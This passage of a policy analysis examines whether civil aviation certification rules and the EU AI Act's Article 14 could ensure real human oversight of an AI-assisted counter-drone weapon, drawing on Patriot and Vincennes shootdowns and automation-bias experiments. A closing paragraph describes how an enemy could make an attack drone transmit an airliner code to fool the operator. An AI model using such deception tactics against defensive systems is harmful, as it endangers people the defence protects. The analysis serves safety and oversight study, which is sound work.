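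Its remaining recommendations were more ambitious. The FAA should develop robust methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses and write them into its rules and guidance. It should also set design standards for tools that help a crew find the most important problem among many alerts, and require airliners to carry the tools. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already noted in 2002 that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, so the FAA had known about this gap for at least 16 years before the first crash.

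### What has changed since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. One of the Act's provisions, in the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, requires manufacturers to use realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. Manufacturers must base these assumptions on test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of the scientific consensus. But the requirement applies only after the FAA has issued certain regulations. In early 2021, the agency was just starting to review research on how quickly pilots respond to alerts (FAA, 2021).

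The law on alerts is firmer. Since 27 December 2022, the FAA can't approve a new airliner type unless its alerting system distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to do first. This requirement is close to what the NTSB wanted, but it doesn't apply if the manufacturer filed its application before 27 December 2020.

Congress set separate conditions for the MAX family. FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes two additions, an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way for pilots to shut off stall and overspeed alerts. Their deadlines depended on the approval of the MAX 10, the largest version, which the FAA certified on 20 October 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that newly certificated 737s must have the additions from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft by October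 2029. Some passengers may therefore fly on a MAX without them almost eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

An alert that pilots can't silence distracts them from the problem it is supposed to help them solve. The control column shook throughout the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, long after the crew had understood that something was wrong.

According to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*, the boards that assess training for a new airliner must now include airline pilots with different levels of experience, from American and foreign carriers. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's training proposals independently. Until the FAA has set the training requirements, the manufacturer may not offer buyers a rebate linked to how much training their pilots will need. These changes make the assumption of a "trained crew" depend somewhat less on the company selling the aircraft.

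The manufacturers' association GAMA has published methods of its own. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) has the analyst identify a possible crew error, judge how severe it would be without safeguards, identify safeguards, and judge the severity again. Applied to the descent knob, this would probably catch the ambiguous "30" before anyone built a simulator. It would help less with a combination of alerts that the analyst hadn't thought of, which is how the MAX assessment went wrong. *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) adds advice on choosing pilots who represent the eventual users, rather than relying on test pilots.

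The wording of Section 25.1302 has not changed since 2013, and the FAA still listed its circular from that year as current guidance in September 2025. Manufacturers now have better advice on how to question their assumptions about pilots, but the section doesn't specify how many simultaneous alerts to include in a trial or how many seconds to allow for a response.

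## Have civilian rules been adapted for military systems before?

Air forces do not have to follow section 25.1302 or its European counterpart. EU aviation law does not cover military aircraft, and each country sets its own rules for them. Even so, *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* describes adapting civil standards as common practice in military aviation. The paper is by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, who work for Airbus's defence division.

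### A catalogue with many sources

Military aviation authorities in Europe share the European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria (EMACC) Handbook* (2018), a catalogue of safety criteria for military aircraft. It covers crewed aircraft, drones and drone control stations. The example console steers interceptor drones, so part of it might count as a control station, but the handbook would not cover the gun.

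Each entry in the catalogue combines a general criterion with a list of more detailed rules. The entry on alerts, for example, requires warnings to appear in the operator's main field of vision and to be noticeable in time to act. It suggests tests with people in full mission equipment. It also lists rules that an authority could use for the details, including the civil rule on warnings and cautions (section 25.1322), a NATO standard and the British Def Stan 00-970.

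The Europeans took the structure from MIL-HDBK-516, a handbook that the US Air Force controls. The American list had grown in response to incidents and failures, so some sections overlapped and the Europeans merged them. Def Stan 00-970, which contains the UK's own design requirements for military aircraft, sets one level of safety for combat aircraft and another for support aircraft.

The European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria (EMACC) Guidebook* (2014) lets an authority using the catalogue choose among the detailed standards, but not negotiate the criteria. If a criterion doesn't apply, for instance because the aircraft has no propellers, the authority has to record why. The guidebook says this tailoring is not a way to relax the criteria and may make the rules for a military aircraft stricter.

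This procedure would suit a military version of Article 14, because the console's maker would have to justify to an outside authority any limit on the operator's abilities.

### From an airliner to a tanker

Suppose an air force wants to turn an airliner into a tanker that refuels other aircraft in the air. The guidebook divides the work into five steps:

1. The authority describes the aircraft's design, roles and missions, and sets a safety objective.
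2. It goes through the catalogue and records which criteria apply.
3. It picks a standard for each of them. The EU's civil code for large aeroplanes, CS-25, can serve as the main source. Where that code has no suitable rule, for instance on flying with night-vision goggles, the authority borrows from another code or writes a new requirement.
4. It checks that the requirements don't contradict each other or mix different levels of safety.
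5. It approves the result, called the certification basis, and the manufacturer has to show that the aircraft complies.

The US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, which Boeing developed from the 767 airliner, went through a similar process. The FAA approved the modified airliner in December 2017, and in September 2018 it issued a supplemental certificate that covered the refuelling equipment and other military systems.

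The KC-46 also shows the limits of a civil certificate, because the tanker could fly safely even though its operator couldn't always see what the military equipment was doing. The operator steers the refuelling boom using cameras, and in some lighting the picture was too poor to show that the boom was scraping the other aircraft. The Air Force accepted its first KC-46 in January 2019, before Boeing had fixed this.

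Buyers are supposed to catch such problems in a separate process. The European Defence Agency distinguishes certification, which covers safety, from *qualification*, in which the buyer checks that the aircraft performs as the contract requires. Qualification would probably cover a weapon operator's ability to spot a wrong label. If so, an authority could certify the aircraft without testing that ability, and the buyer would test it only if the contract required it.

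According to the European Defence Agency's handbook, any alteration to a converted airliner without civil approval may invalidate all of its civil certificates, and the military operator is responsible for its airworthiness in any case. A ministry that bought a weapon interface with a civil certificate would run the same risk the first time it changed the software without civil approval.

### How well has this worked?

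European countries have also agreed on common procedures for certifying military aircraft and the organisations that design and produce them, set out in the European Defence Agency's *EMAR 21* (2025). Baines Simmons' *A Common Language for Military Airworthiness* traces these procedures to EASA's civil rules. The consultancy reports that the common procedures helped three national authorities coordinate the certification paperwork when F-16 fighters went to Ukraine and Romania in 2025. That is good evidence that authorities can use each other's work, but it doesn't show whether the aircraft are safer.

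The method also works for aircraft that are not derived from a civil design. The Italian Ministry of Defence (2025) uses its own rule to tailor special conditions and to check that a certification basis is complete. The rule is the starting point for military designs that have no existing code, which would often include weapon interfaces.

### From a light aircraft to a drone

NATO made a bigger change to a civil code when it wrote STANAG 4671, its 2009 airworthiness standard for military drones. It started with CS-23, the EU's code for small aeroplanes, and removed the paragraphs on skis, seats and safety belts. It added requirements for features that small aeroplanes don't normally have, such as automatic take-off and landing, the control of several drones at once, and a strategy for when the control link is lost.

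The standard applies to fixed-wing drones between 150 kilograms and 20 tonnes, so the console's interceptors would be too light. When the European Defence Agency published its guidebook in 2014, no code covered drones under 150 kilograms. Armed forces mostly flew them over closed ranges and in areas of active operations, which kept them away from the public. That approach would not work for a base on the edge of a town.

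The European Defence Agency's handbook later cited the new requirement on lost links as a source for a criterion that a weapon system should go into a "predetermined state" if it loses its link during an engagement. This criterion is more specific than the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, which has no separate clause on lost communications.

The criterion doesn't specify which state to choose. An interceptor that loses its link could continue to the target, turn back or come down in an empty field. Continuing might be best if the target is certainly an attack drone, but worst if the operator was about to recall the interceptor because the target was a civilian aircraft. The maker has to choose in advance, so the choice will sometimes be wrong.

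### What the handbook requires of weapons

Most of the handbook's weapon criteria protect the aircraft and its crew. For example, gases from a gun must not endanger the aircraft, and a bomb must not arm until it has separated from the aircraft. The crew must get an indication if a weapon fails to release.

A few criteria come closer to human oversight. Crew interfaces must reduce the potential for human error and offer a simple way to correct errors. Weapon controls need protection against accidental firing. But these requirements would do little to stop an operator from deliberately firing at a hobbyist's quadcopter because the screen had labelled it "hostile".

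The strictest clause requires that the crew alone control the operation and direction of lasers on aircraft. If a designer replaced the console's gun with a laser and applied this clause literally, Veto mode would be illegal, because in that mode the console aims and fires by itself. The clause may well be there to protect people's eyes, but it shows that a certification code can reserve a function for people in one plain sentence.

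The lists of sources show that civil aviation has little to offer here. The entries on guns, bombs and missiles list no EASA rule, as expected, since airliners don't carry weapons. More surprisingly, the entries on crew interfaces and workload don't cite CS 25.1302, which Europe had adopted more than a decade before this edition. They cite older rules on the position and movement of controls, and on instruments and alerts. An authority can still add CS 25.1302, because the guidebook allows standards from outside the catalogue.

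A civil baseline with a military supplement has therefore worked for flying the aircraft, but it has not yet been shown to work for releasing weapons. An aircraft could meet all the criteria described here, release a bomb safely, and still hit the wrong target. De Cacqueray and colleagues run into the same limit with a hypothetical target-recognition system. They give it the lowest design assurance level, which requires the least rigorous development, because its mistakes don't affect flight safety.

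Another reason for caution is who bears the extra risk. The guidebook notes that an air force may, for military purposes, lower the safety target during a mission. A crew that takes off in a damaged aircraft to rescue other soldiers accepts most of the extra risk itself. But if the console's makers accepted more mistaken shots during an attack, much of the extra risk would fall on people in the town.

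### How the AI Act gets into aviation

Civil aviation is now adapting the AI Act in a similar way. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the EU has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. The Act's rules on human oversight don't apply directly to an AI system in an airliner. EASA is responding to Article 108 with detailed specifications, proposed in NPA 2025-07.

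This technique could work for weapons. A parliament could tell its defence ministry to take Article 14 into account in its rules for weapon interfaces, without making any weapon subject to the AI Act. The ministry could then change any parts that don't suit weapons, such as the assumption that a stopped system is safe.

"Take into account" is a weak instruction, though, and its effect depends heavily on who receives it. EASA doesn't build or operate airliners, whereas a defence ministry would write the rules, buy the weapon and use it. Some countries already keep their military airworthiness authority separate from the office that buys aircraft, and they could likewise separate the authority that sets rules for weapon interfaces from the office that buys the weapons.

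The technique also leaves out Article 26, which requires overseers to have competence, training and authority. Article 108 refers to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which contains Articles 13 and 14, but Article 26 is in Section 3. The omission may not matter much in aviation, because other rules already govern pilots' licences and training. An army that copied only Section 2 would have a stop button but no rule allowing the operator to press it without asking the commander.

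### What EASA makes of human oversight

EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 and gave the public three months to comment. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). AI assurance is the evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably.

The agency sorts AI by the relationship between the system and its user. EASA (2026) describes four levels, which correspond roughly to parts of the console:

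| Level | Relationship | Closest match on the console |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI collects and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions | None |
| 1 | AI helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Watch mode |
| 2 | AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Veto mode |
| 3 | AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time | An interceptor with a jammed link |

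Approve mode falls between Levels 1 and 2, because the console recommends a shot and carries it out once the operator agrees. A weapon can also change level during an engagement. The interceptor starts under supervision and moves to Level 3 when an enemy jams the link, though nobody has chosen that level. A military version of the scheme would have to classify a weapon by the highest level it could reach, including by accident.

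The 2025 proposal addresses Levels 1 and 2, which Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, describes as AI-based assistance and human-AI teaming. For human oversight, EASA wants people to have a clear and workable role that includes training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. It warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

Recovery is a useful addition to Article 14, which requires a way to stop the system but not to restart it. An operator who stops the console because of a wrong label needs to restart the rest of the defence before the next drone arrives.

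EASA also suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. For the console, they would ask whether an operator could oversee forty drones in fog with a jammed link, as well as two drones on a clear day. EASA makes explicit a question that Article 14 arguably implies by requiring effective oversight.

Under another of EASA's ideas, an AI tool that an aviation organisation uses in its own work may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

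The same principle would work well for the console's classifier. A maker who claimed that the classifier needs little testing because a person approves every shot would first have to show that the operator has enough time and a separate source of evidence to check the label. An operator who sees only "hostile, 94%" has nothing to check it against, so the classifier would need much stricter testing.

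### An unfinished adaptation

The first proposal is generic. EASA planned a second for 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. EASA's plan lists rules on air crews, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and drone traffic among those that may change. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* did not list the second proposal at the end of May, and the agency's summary for a conference in September still mentioned only the first.

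Even the final specifications may not be binding. De Cacqueray and colleagues report that EASA planned to begin with "soft law", which gives manufacturers more freedom in how they comply. No one can yet cite certified flight decks as proof that Article 14 works there.

EASA is already considering systems with less supervision. In June 2026 it released a draft of its third concept paper on AI, which extends its guidance to Level 3. EASA (2026) says the human user in Level 3 operations may be at a remote location or not present at all.

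It is hard to see how Article 14 would apply without a human user. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties for ineffective oversight, argues that the article requires a human who can override the system, though that person need not be present. A remote supervisor could meet that requirement if the link holds, but the requirement can't be met if nobody is supervising. EASA is also writing its Level 3 guidance for aircraft meant to avoid collisions, so the guidance would be poor support for a weapon without live supervision.

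### Civilian checklists for military AI

The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI was a more direct attempt to bring civilian rules into defence. Its authors came from defence ministries, universities and companies such as Airbus, Thales and MBDA. It has a chapter on human factors with a table of requirements, and it discusses how military systems could comply with both civilian and defence regulation.

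The white paper also draws on civilian standards, including the ISO/IEC documents on AI and ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, which sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns during design. Definitions are probably the easiest thing to borrow, since "controllability" can mean the same in a factory and on a military base. But the white paper calls its approach "food for thought", and no ministry has to adopt its requirements. It also recommends a plan for managing AI standards in defence, which suggests that it doesn't treat the existing ones as sufficient.

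One project it covers is an assessment of the Future Combat Air System, a programme that France, Germany and Spain launched to develop a new fighter that would fly alongside drones. The assessment applied the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2020 with civilian products in mind. The list's questions for developers include whether the people overseeing a system have had specific training and whether they can safely abort an operation.

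Asking questions like these takes little effort and can expose a problem early. The console's designers would have to answer the question about aborting once for interceptor drones and again for gun rounds. If they did this before drawing the first screen, they would know that the display has to distinguish between the two weapons.

The weakness is that developers assess themselves. An airworthiness authority would ask for evidence that operators can abort, but here developers can say so without ever testing an operator in a simulator, and their answer doesn't need outside approval.

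De Cacqueray and colleagues doubt that EASA's AI specifications will be enough for military aircraft. They think new military standards may have to cover how critical a system is to the mission, how well it withstands combat, and ethics. Their analysis covers only how engineers develop and check machine-learning systems. It leaves out human factors, so someone still has to do a similar analysis for the operator.

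### Should the AI Act or the law of war come first?

A 2025 paper from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of research institutes, proposes the AI Act as a model for military rules. So does Finabel, an organisation that promotes cooperation between European armies. Recital 24 of the Act itself supports the opposing view, that international humanitarian law should be the main basis for those rules.

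Those who want humanitarian law to take precedence have a strong argument about aims, because the AI Act has no way to weigh risks against military advantage. A console could give its operator all five abilities in Article 14 and still be used for an unlawful attack. Humanitarian law also has a procedure for reviewing weapons before they enter service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to carry out a *weapons review*, which determines whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use in some or all circumstances.

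But Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method for the review, and humanitarian law has no provisions on screens or stop buttons. The AI Act and the flight-deck rules are more useful on those points.

The airworthiness catalogue suggests a way to use both, because it already keeps the criterion apart from the standards and the evidence. Humanitarian law could supply the criterion and civilian rules the starting point for the standards. An entry for the console might look like this:

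| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The operator can cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military |
| Civilian standards | Article 14 on intervening and stopping; section 25.1302 on information, feedback and intervention |
| Military supplement | The screen shows whether recall still works; the gun may fire only where the commander has accepted that nobody can cancel the shot |
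| Evidence | Trials in which a target turns out to be a civilian aircraft after launch, with and without jamming |

The handbook's criteria on accidental firing and safe release don't cover this situation. Even if they did, an authority would have to decide how late the operator must still be able to cancel, and no civil code contains a figure to start from. Five seconds before impact might be plenty for an interceptor over farmland but far too late for one over a school.

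## Would civilian display and training rules keep operators from over-relying on a weapon's AI?

An operator with enough time to cancel a shot will only do so if something on the screen or in their training makes them doubt the target. Article 14 of the AI Act calls for overseers to know the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. The flight-deck guidance also calls for a display of the automation's current mode and next action. Designers can put most of this on a screen and armies can teach the rest, but it is less clear that operators would then approve fewer wrong target labels.

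### A new threat screen

Suppose the console is in Veto mode and is following a small object, track 14, towards the base. A designer who applied the civilian provisions might change the screen like this:

| Element | Original screen | Redesigned screen | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | "Veto" | "VETO: fires by itself inside the zone" | Flight-deck guidance |
| Reason for the label | None | "Speed and radio signal match an attack drone. Next most likely: hobby drone" | Article 14, interpreting output |
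| Confidence | "Hostile, 94%" | "In tests, 94 of 100 tracks with this score were hostile. Not tested in fog" | Article 14, knowing the limits |
| Missing data | None | "No camera image. Friendly codes not loaded" | Article 14, noticing anomalies |
| Next action | None | "Launches interceptor drone in 12 seconds unless blocked. Recall link good" | Flight-deck guidance |

The reasons have to come from the data the classifier used. A separate program that writes a plausible explanation afterwards could make a wrong label more convincing.

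The line on missing data shows whether the console sent the object an identification request and got no reply, or could not send one. The two cases look the same on the original screen, but a missing reply counts against the object only if a request was sent.

Showing five lines of text for each of forty tracks would overwhelm an operator, so the full text should appear only for the selected track. Any other track that lacks important data should have a small mark.

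### What a Patriot crew saw

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army battery in Kuwait fired a Patriot missile at a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. A symbol on the battery's radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at the Patriot crew. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the track an electronic identity query and got no reply.

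The symbol was wrong because the computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad, covering types from all over the world and not just Iraq's. A jet descending towards its base fitted them. The Tornado didn't reply because its identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery also hadn't loaded one of the codes that all coalition aircraft were using. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew saw little of the wider air picture.

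The redesigned screen would have shown this crew the reasons for the symbol and warned them about the missing codes and link to headquarters. This information covers three of the inquiry's eight contributory factors. The screen could not have revealed the fault in the Tornado, and it would not have changed the rules of engagement or the aircraft's route.

An operator could read five lines in a minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two accounts may measure from different moments. The British inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A note that the label was new and might still change could have been more useful than a full explanation.

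In a second incident, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Hawley, US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the main combat phase, two of them against friendly aircraft.

### When 94% means 14%

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's displays, software and operating rules were poorly suited to the war. The system ran largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

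The same imbalance would make the console's confidence figure misleading. Suppose its makers tested it on equal numbers of hostile and harmless drones, and 94 of every 100 tracks with a certain score were hostile. Over a town where only one drone in a hundred is hostile, only about 14% of the tracks with that score would be hostile. An operator who relied on the figure would shoot down mostly harmless drones, even though it was accurate in the test.

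A console that showed the test figure without this context should arguably fail Article 14's requirement that operators be able to interpret the system's output. The makers could adjust the figure for local traffic, but they would need a fair estimate of how many hostile drones to expect, and that number can change overnight.

### Trained to trust the machine

Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had revealed Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft, but that this information never reached the crews' training or procedures. Patriot's culture instead emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Army investigators criticised the training as rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions.

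The training was also narrow. Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had weakened, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Crews also didn't practise for false targets in simulators, according to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004).

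A person approved the shot in some of these incidents. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that Patriot was then in a semi-automatic mode and that an operator confirmed the wrong target. The console's Approve mode works much the same way.

Civilian rules would have helped most with Patriot's known fault, which was that it sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles. Rules like Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act would have required someone to tell the crews about it.

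The makers also have to know how people use the weapon. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes an earlier Patriot accident in which the computer tracked incoming missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the problem and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Their instructions for use would probably have left out a warning about long running times for the same reason.

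Hawley's review of earlier Patriot assessments gives less reason to hope that display rules would solve the problem. Those assessments examined controls, displays and symbols, the kind of features MIL-STD-1472 covers, and relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews. The methods barely changed as the software took over more of the work. When tests revealed problems with human performance, officials often called them training issues to fix later, and mostly never fixed them.

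After the war, the Army changed Patriot's software and tested a new command centre to give crews a better picture of the airspace. In the test, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required performance, so the test couldn't show clearly whether the new design worked.

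### The *Vincennes*: correct data, wrong belief

On 3 July 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter while fighting Iranian gunboats. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the Pentagon first said the aircraft was diving outside its normal air corridor, but Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found that it was climbing inside the corridor.

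The ship's Aegis combat system had not malfunctioned. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet*, written before the Navy published its findings, reported that the large screens the captain was probably watching did not show speed or altitude. The radar operators had those figures on their own screens, so the captain depended on what others told him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, the Navy faulted one officer for not adequately verifying the information he passed on.

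This was close to the opposite of automation bias, because the crew believed something that contradicted their equipment's readings. The flight-deck rule would have helped the captain, since it requires displays to show the information people need for their tasks. A number with an upward arrow on the large screen might have made him question the reports of a dive. The rule would have helped the radar operators less, because they already had the altitude in front of them and still got it wrong.

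The example console has a similar weakness. The commander in the other building relies on the voice link and sees none of the data about track 14. If the operator misreads the screen, the commander cannot tell, so the redesign should give the commander a copy of the threat screen.

### Similar automation, different habits

Patriot and Aegis give operators almost the same choices. In both, operators can identify tracks by hand or let the software do it, and they can fire the weapon themselves or let the system fire unless they stop it. Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army used Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis. The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained crews to trust it. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track and taught them that the equipment could fail.

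Both services still shot down aircraft they shouldn't have, and the Navy's scepticism had limits. Under a 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues, crews were to send aircraft to look at a contact that didn't answer the identity query, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. A crew that followed this advice might well have fired at the Tornado too.

The comparison can't settle which approach is safer, because it covers two organisations and a handful of accidents, and Patriot crews often had to deal with ballistic missiles, which leave very little time. It does show that an army can badly use a screen that worked well in another organisation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. This seems too strong, because the default mode, staffing and training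 are all decided after the design and clearly matter.

Kahn and colleagues find a similar contrast in civil aviation. Airbus builds hard limits into its aircraft that prevent the pilot from making certain dangerous manoeuvres. Boeing mostly uses soft limits, which warn the pilot but can be overridden. Both companies' aircraft have good safety records. Problems tend to arise when a manufacturer departs from what its pilots have learned to expect, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, or when the protection leaves pilots out of practice.

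The second problem may have contributed to the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched itself off, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. Airbus pilots rarely had to deal with stalls because the automation normally prevented them.

A console with a hard limit would refuse to fire at anything transmitting an airliner's code, while one with a soft limit would warn the operator and accept a second command. The hard limit would protect an airliner like Flight 655, but also any attack drone that copied the code. Either limit should work the same way in every mode, or an operator may rely on a protection that the last mode change removed.

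### What experiments add

Accident reports leave out the wrong labels that operators caught, so they are a poor guide to how often people follow bad advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured how often people do so in a simulated drone strike. Participants saw eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians, for 0.65 seconds apiece. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants classified it as enemy or civilian, heard a robot's opinion, classified it again and decided whether to fire a missile.

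The robot's opinion was random, though participants didn't know this. They did 12 rounds, and the robot disagreed with them in about half.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, the participants who worked with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box, as the console does, still changed their answer in 65.1% of disagreements.

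The participants were students and members of the public, and the task was deliberately unlike real targeting. Nobody told them how accurate the robot was or whether their earlier answers had been right, so it was not unreasonable to follow a robot that seemed competent. An operator with a live camera image can check the advice against it, so real rates of over-reliance could be much lower.

Still, the experiment casts doubt on showing the camera picture before the AI's label. Holbrook and colleagues' participants committed to an answer before they heard the robot's, and most deferred to it anyway. The paper suggests stronger measures, such as a compulsory period of deliberation or advice that appears only on request. Similar measures reduced over-reliance in an earlier study, but that study was about planning healthy meals.

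Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a larger experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI, which could be right or wrong, and could change their answer.

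Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. That rate can't be compared directly with the robot experiment, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching after advice from an AI, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most.

Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that beginners know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise its limits. That is plausible, but people with different backgrounds may differ in other ways too. Also, switching to follow the AI's advice is the right choice when the advice is correct.

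Some of their participants also read that the AI had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that it was still being tested. The difference changed the switching rate by less than two percentage points. A line on the redesigned screen such as "not tested in fog" may therefore have little effect on what operators do. It would probably be better for the console to withhold the percentage in fog and prompt the operator to identify the object from the sensor data.

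More recent work suggests that people trust an AI more for some jobs than for others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study published in November 2025, participants received ethical advice on military decisions from either a robot or a human. Many of those advised by the robot doubted that a machine could understand morality, and none described following it blindly. But people don't always know why they made a choice. The console's advice is also of a different kind, and an operator who distrusts a machine's view on whether a strike is right may still accept its claim that the object on the radar is an attack drone.

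Horowitz (2026) expects that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. His earlier survey gives this some support but also suggests reliance could increase before it falls.

### The law asks only for awareness

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise Article 14's awareness requirement because awareness of automation bias doesn't necessarily reduce it. Some measures that do reduce it, such as a lighter workload, don't raise awareness. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to notify people. The robot experiment shows that notifying people might achieve little, since the robot told every participant that it could be wrong.

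Laux and Ruschemeier also think the Act puts the duty on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties. It mentions automation bias only in the provider's obligations. But tiredness, workload and the social environment also contribute to the bias, and the deployer controls most of these. For example, the army decides how long operators' shifts last, and the console's maker has no control over that.

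Enforcement is also difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely proves that an operator was biased. Often nobody can establish what the right decision was. In hiring, for example, the provider, the employer and a court may all define fairness differently. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the time an overseer spent on each decision.

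They argue that, despite its weak wording on automation bias, Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, so measures against the bias should have to work. They want the Act's technical standards to refer to the current state of research, and suggest that testing a particular oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard". They doubt that lawmakers would require such an expensive test for every high-risk product.

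This reply is stronger for weapons than for most civilian AI. In a simulator, the examiners know which tracks are hostile because they created them. They can compare operators' decisions with and without the AI's label, on the original screen and the new one, and before and after a training course. The cost of these tests is also easier to justify for a weapon than for software that sorts job applications.

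Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that measures against automation bias can make people reject good advice, and that the Act may encourage providers to overcorrect in this way. An employer who ignores a sound recommendation may miss a good candidate, while a weapon operator who does so may let an attack drone reach a building full of people. Training that reduced wrong shots by making operators refuse every recommendation would therefore be useless.

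### What combat changes

Fear affects which mistake an operator would rather risk. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, participants changed their minds less readily when they had first identified the target as civilian, which suggests a reluctance to kill. But the participants were in no danger. A soldier who may die if a hostile target isn't shot could easily lean toward firing. The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship the year before.

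Long quiet periods are a problem too. According to Breaking Defense, Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army study of the Patriot shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". An airline can replace a crew that has reached its limit on working hours, but a base under attack may have no replacements, so its displays need to work for tired operators.

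Protective equipment can make even a well-designed display hard to use. A gas mask narrows the operator's view, and thick gloves make it hard to tap one symbol among forty. If the warning about missing data appears only after a tap, an operator in gloves may never see it. The warning should be on the symbol itself, and trials should include people wearing the full equipment.

High turnover makes the training rules harder to meet. FlightGlobal reports that the crew that shot down the Tornado was newly trained and that the battery had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before. The British inquiry considered the crew fully trained, but found their training hadn't focused on identifying false alarms. If Horowitz and Kahn are right about beginners, a short course that mostly demonstrates how well the console works could increase new operators' trust in it. The course should show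 them wrong labels from the first day.

Enemy deception is the biggest difference from a flight deck, where pilots can normally assume that nobody is trying to fool the sensors. An enemy who learned that the console displays "airliner code received" as a reason to hold fire could make an attack drone send that code, and the operator would see a clear but false reason not to shoot. Designers can make this harder by showing whether the radar, radio and camera agree, since a drone that sends an airliner's code will still look like a drone on camera. Even so, after one successful trick, operators might ignore all such codes, including those from real airliners.

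## Can operators stop, override or double-check a weapon at the speed of combat?

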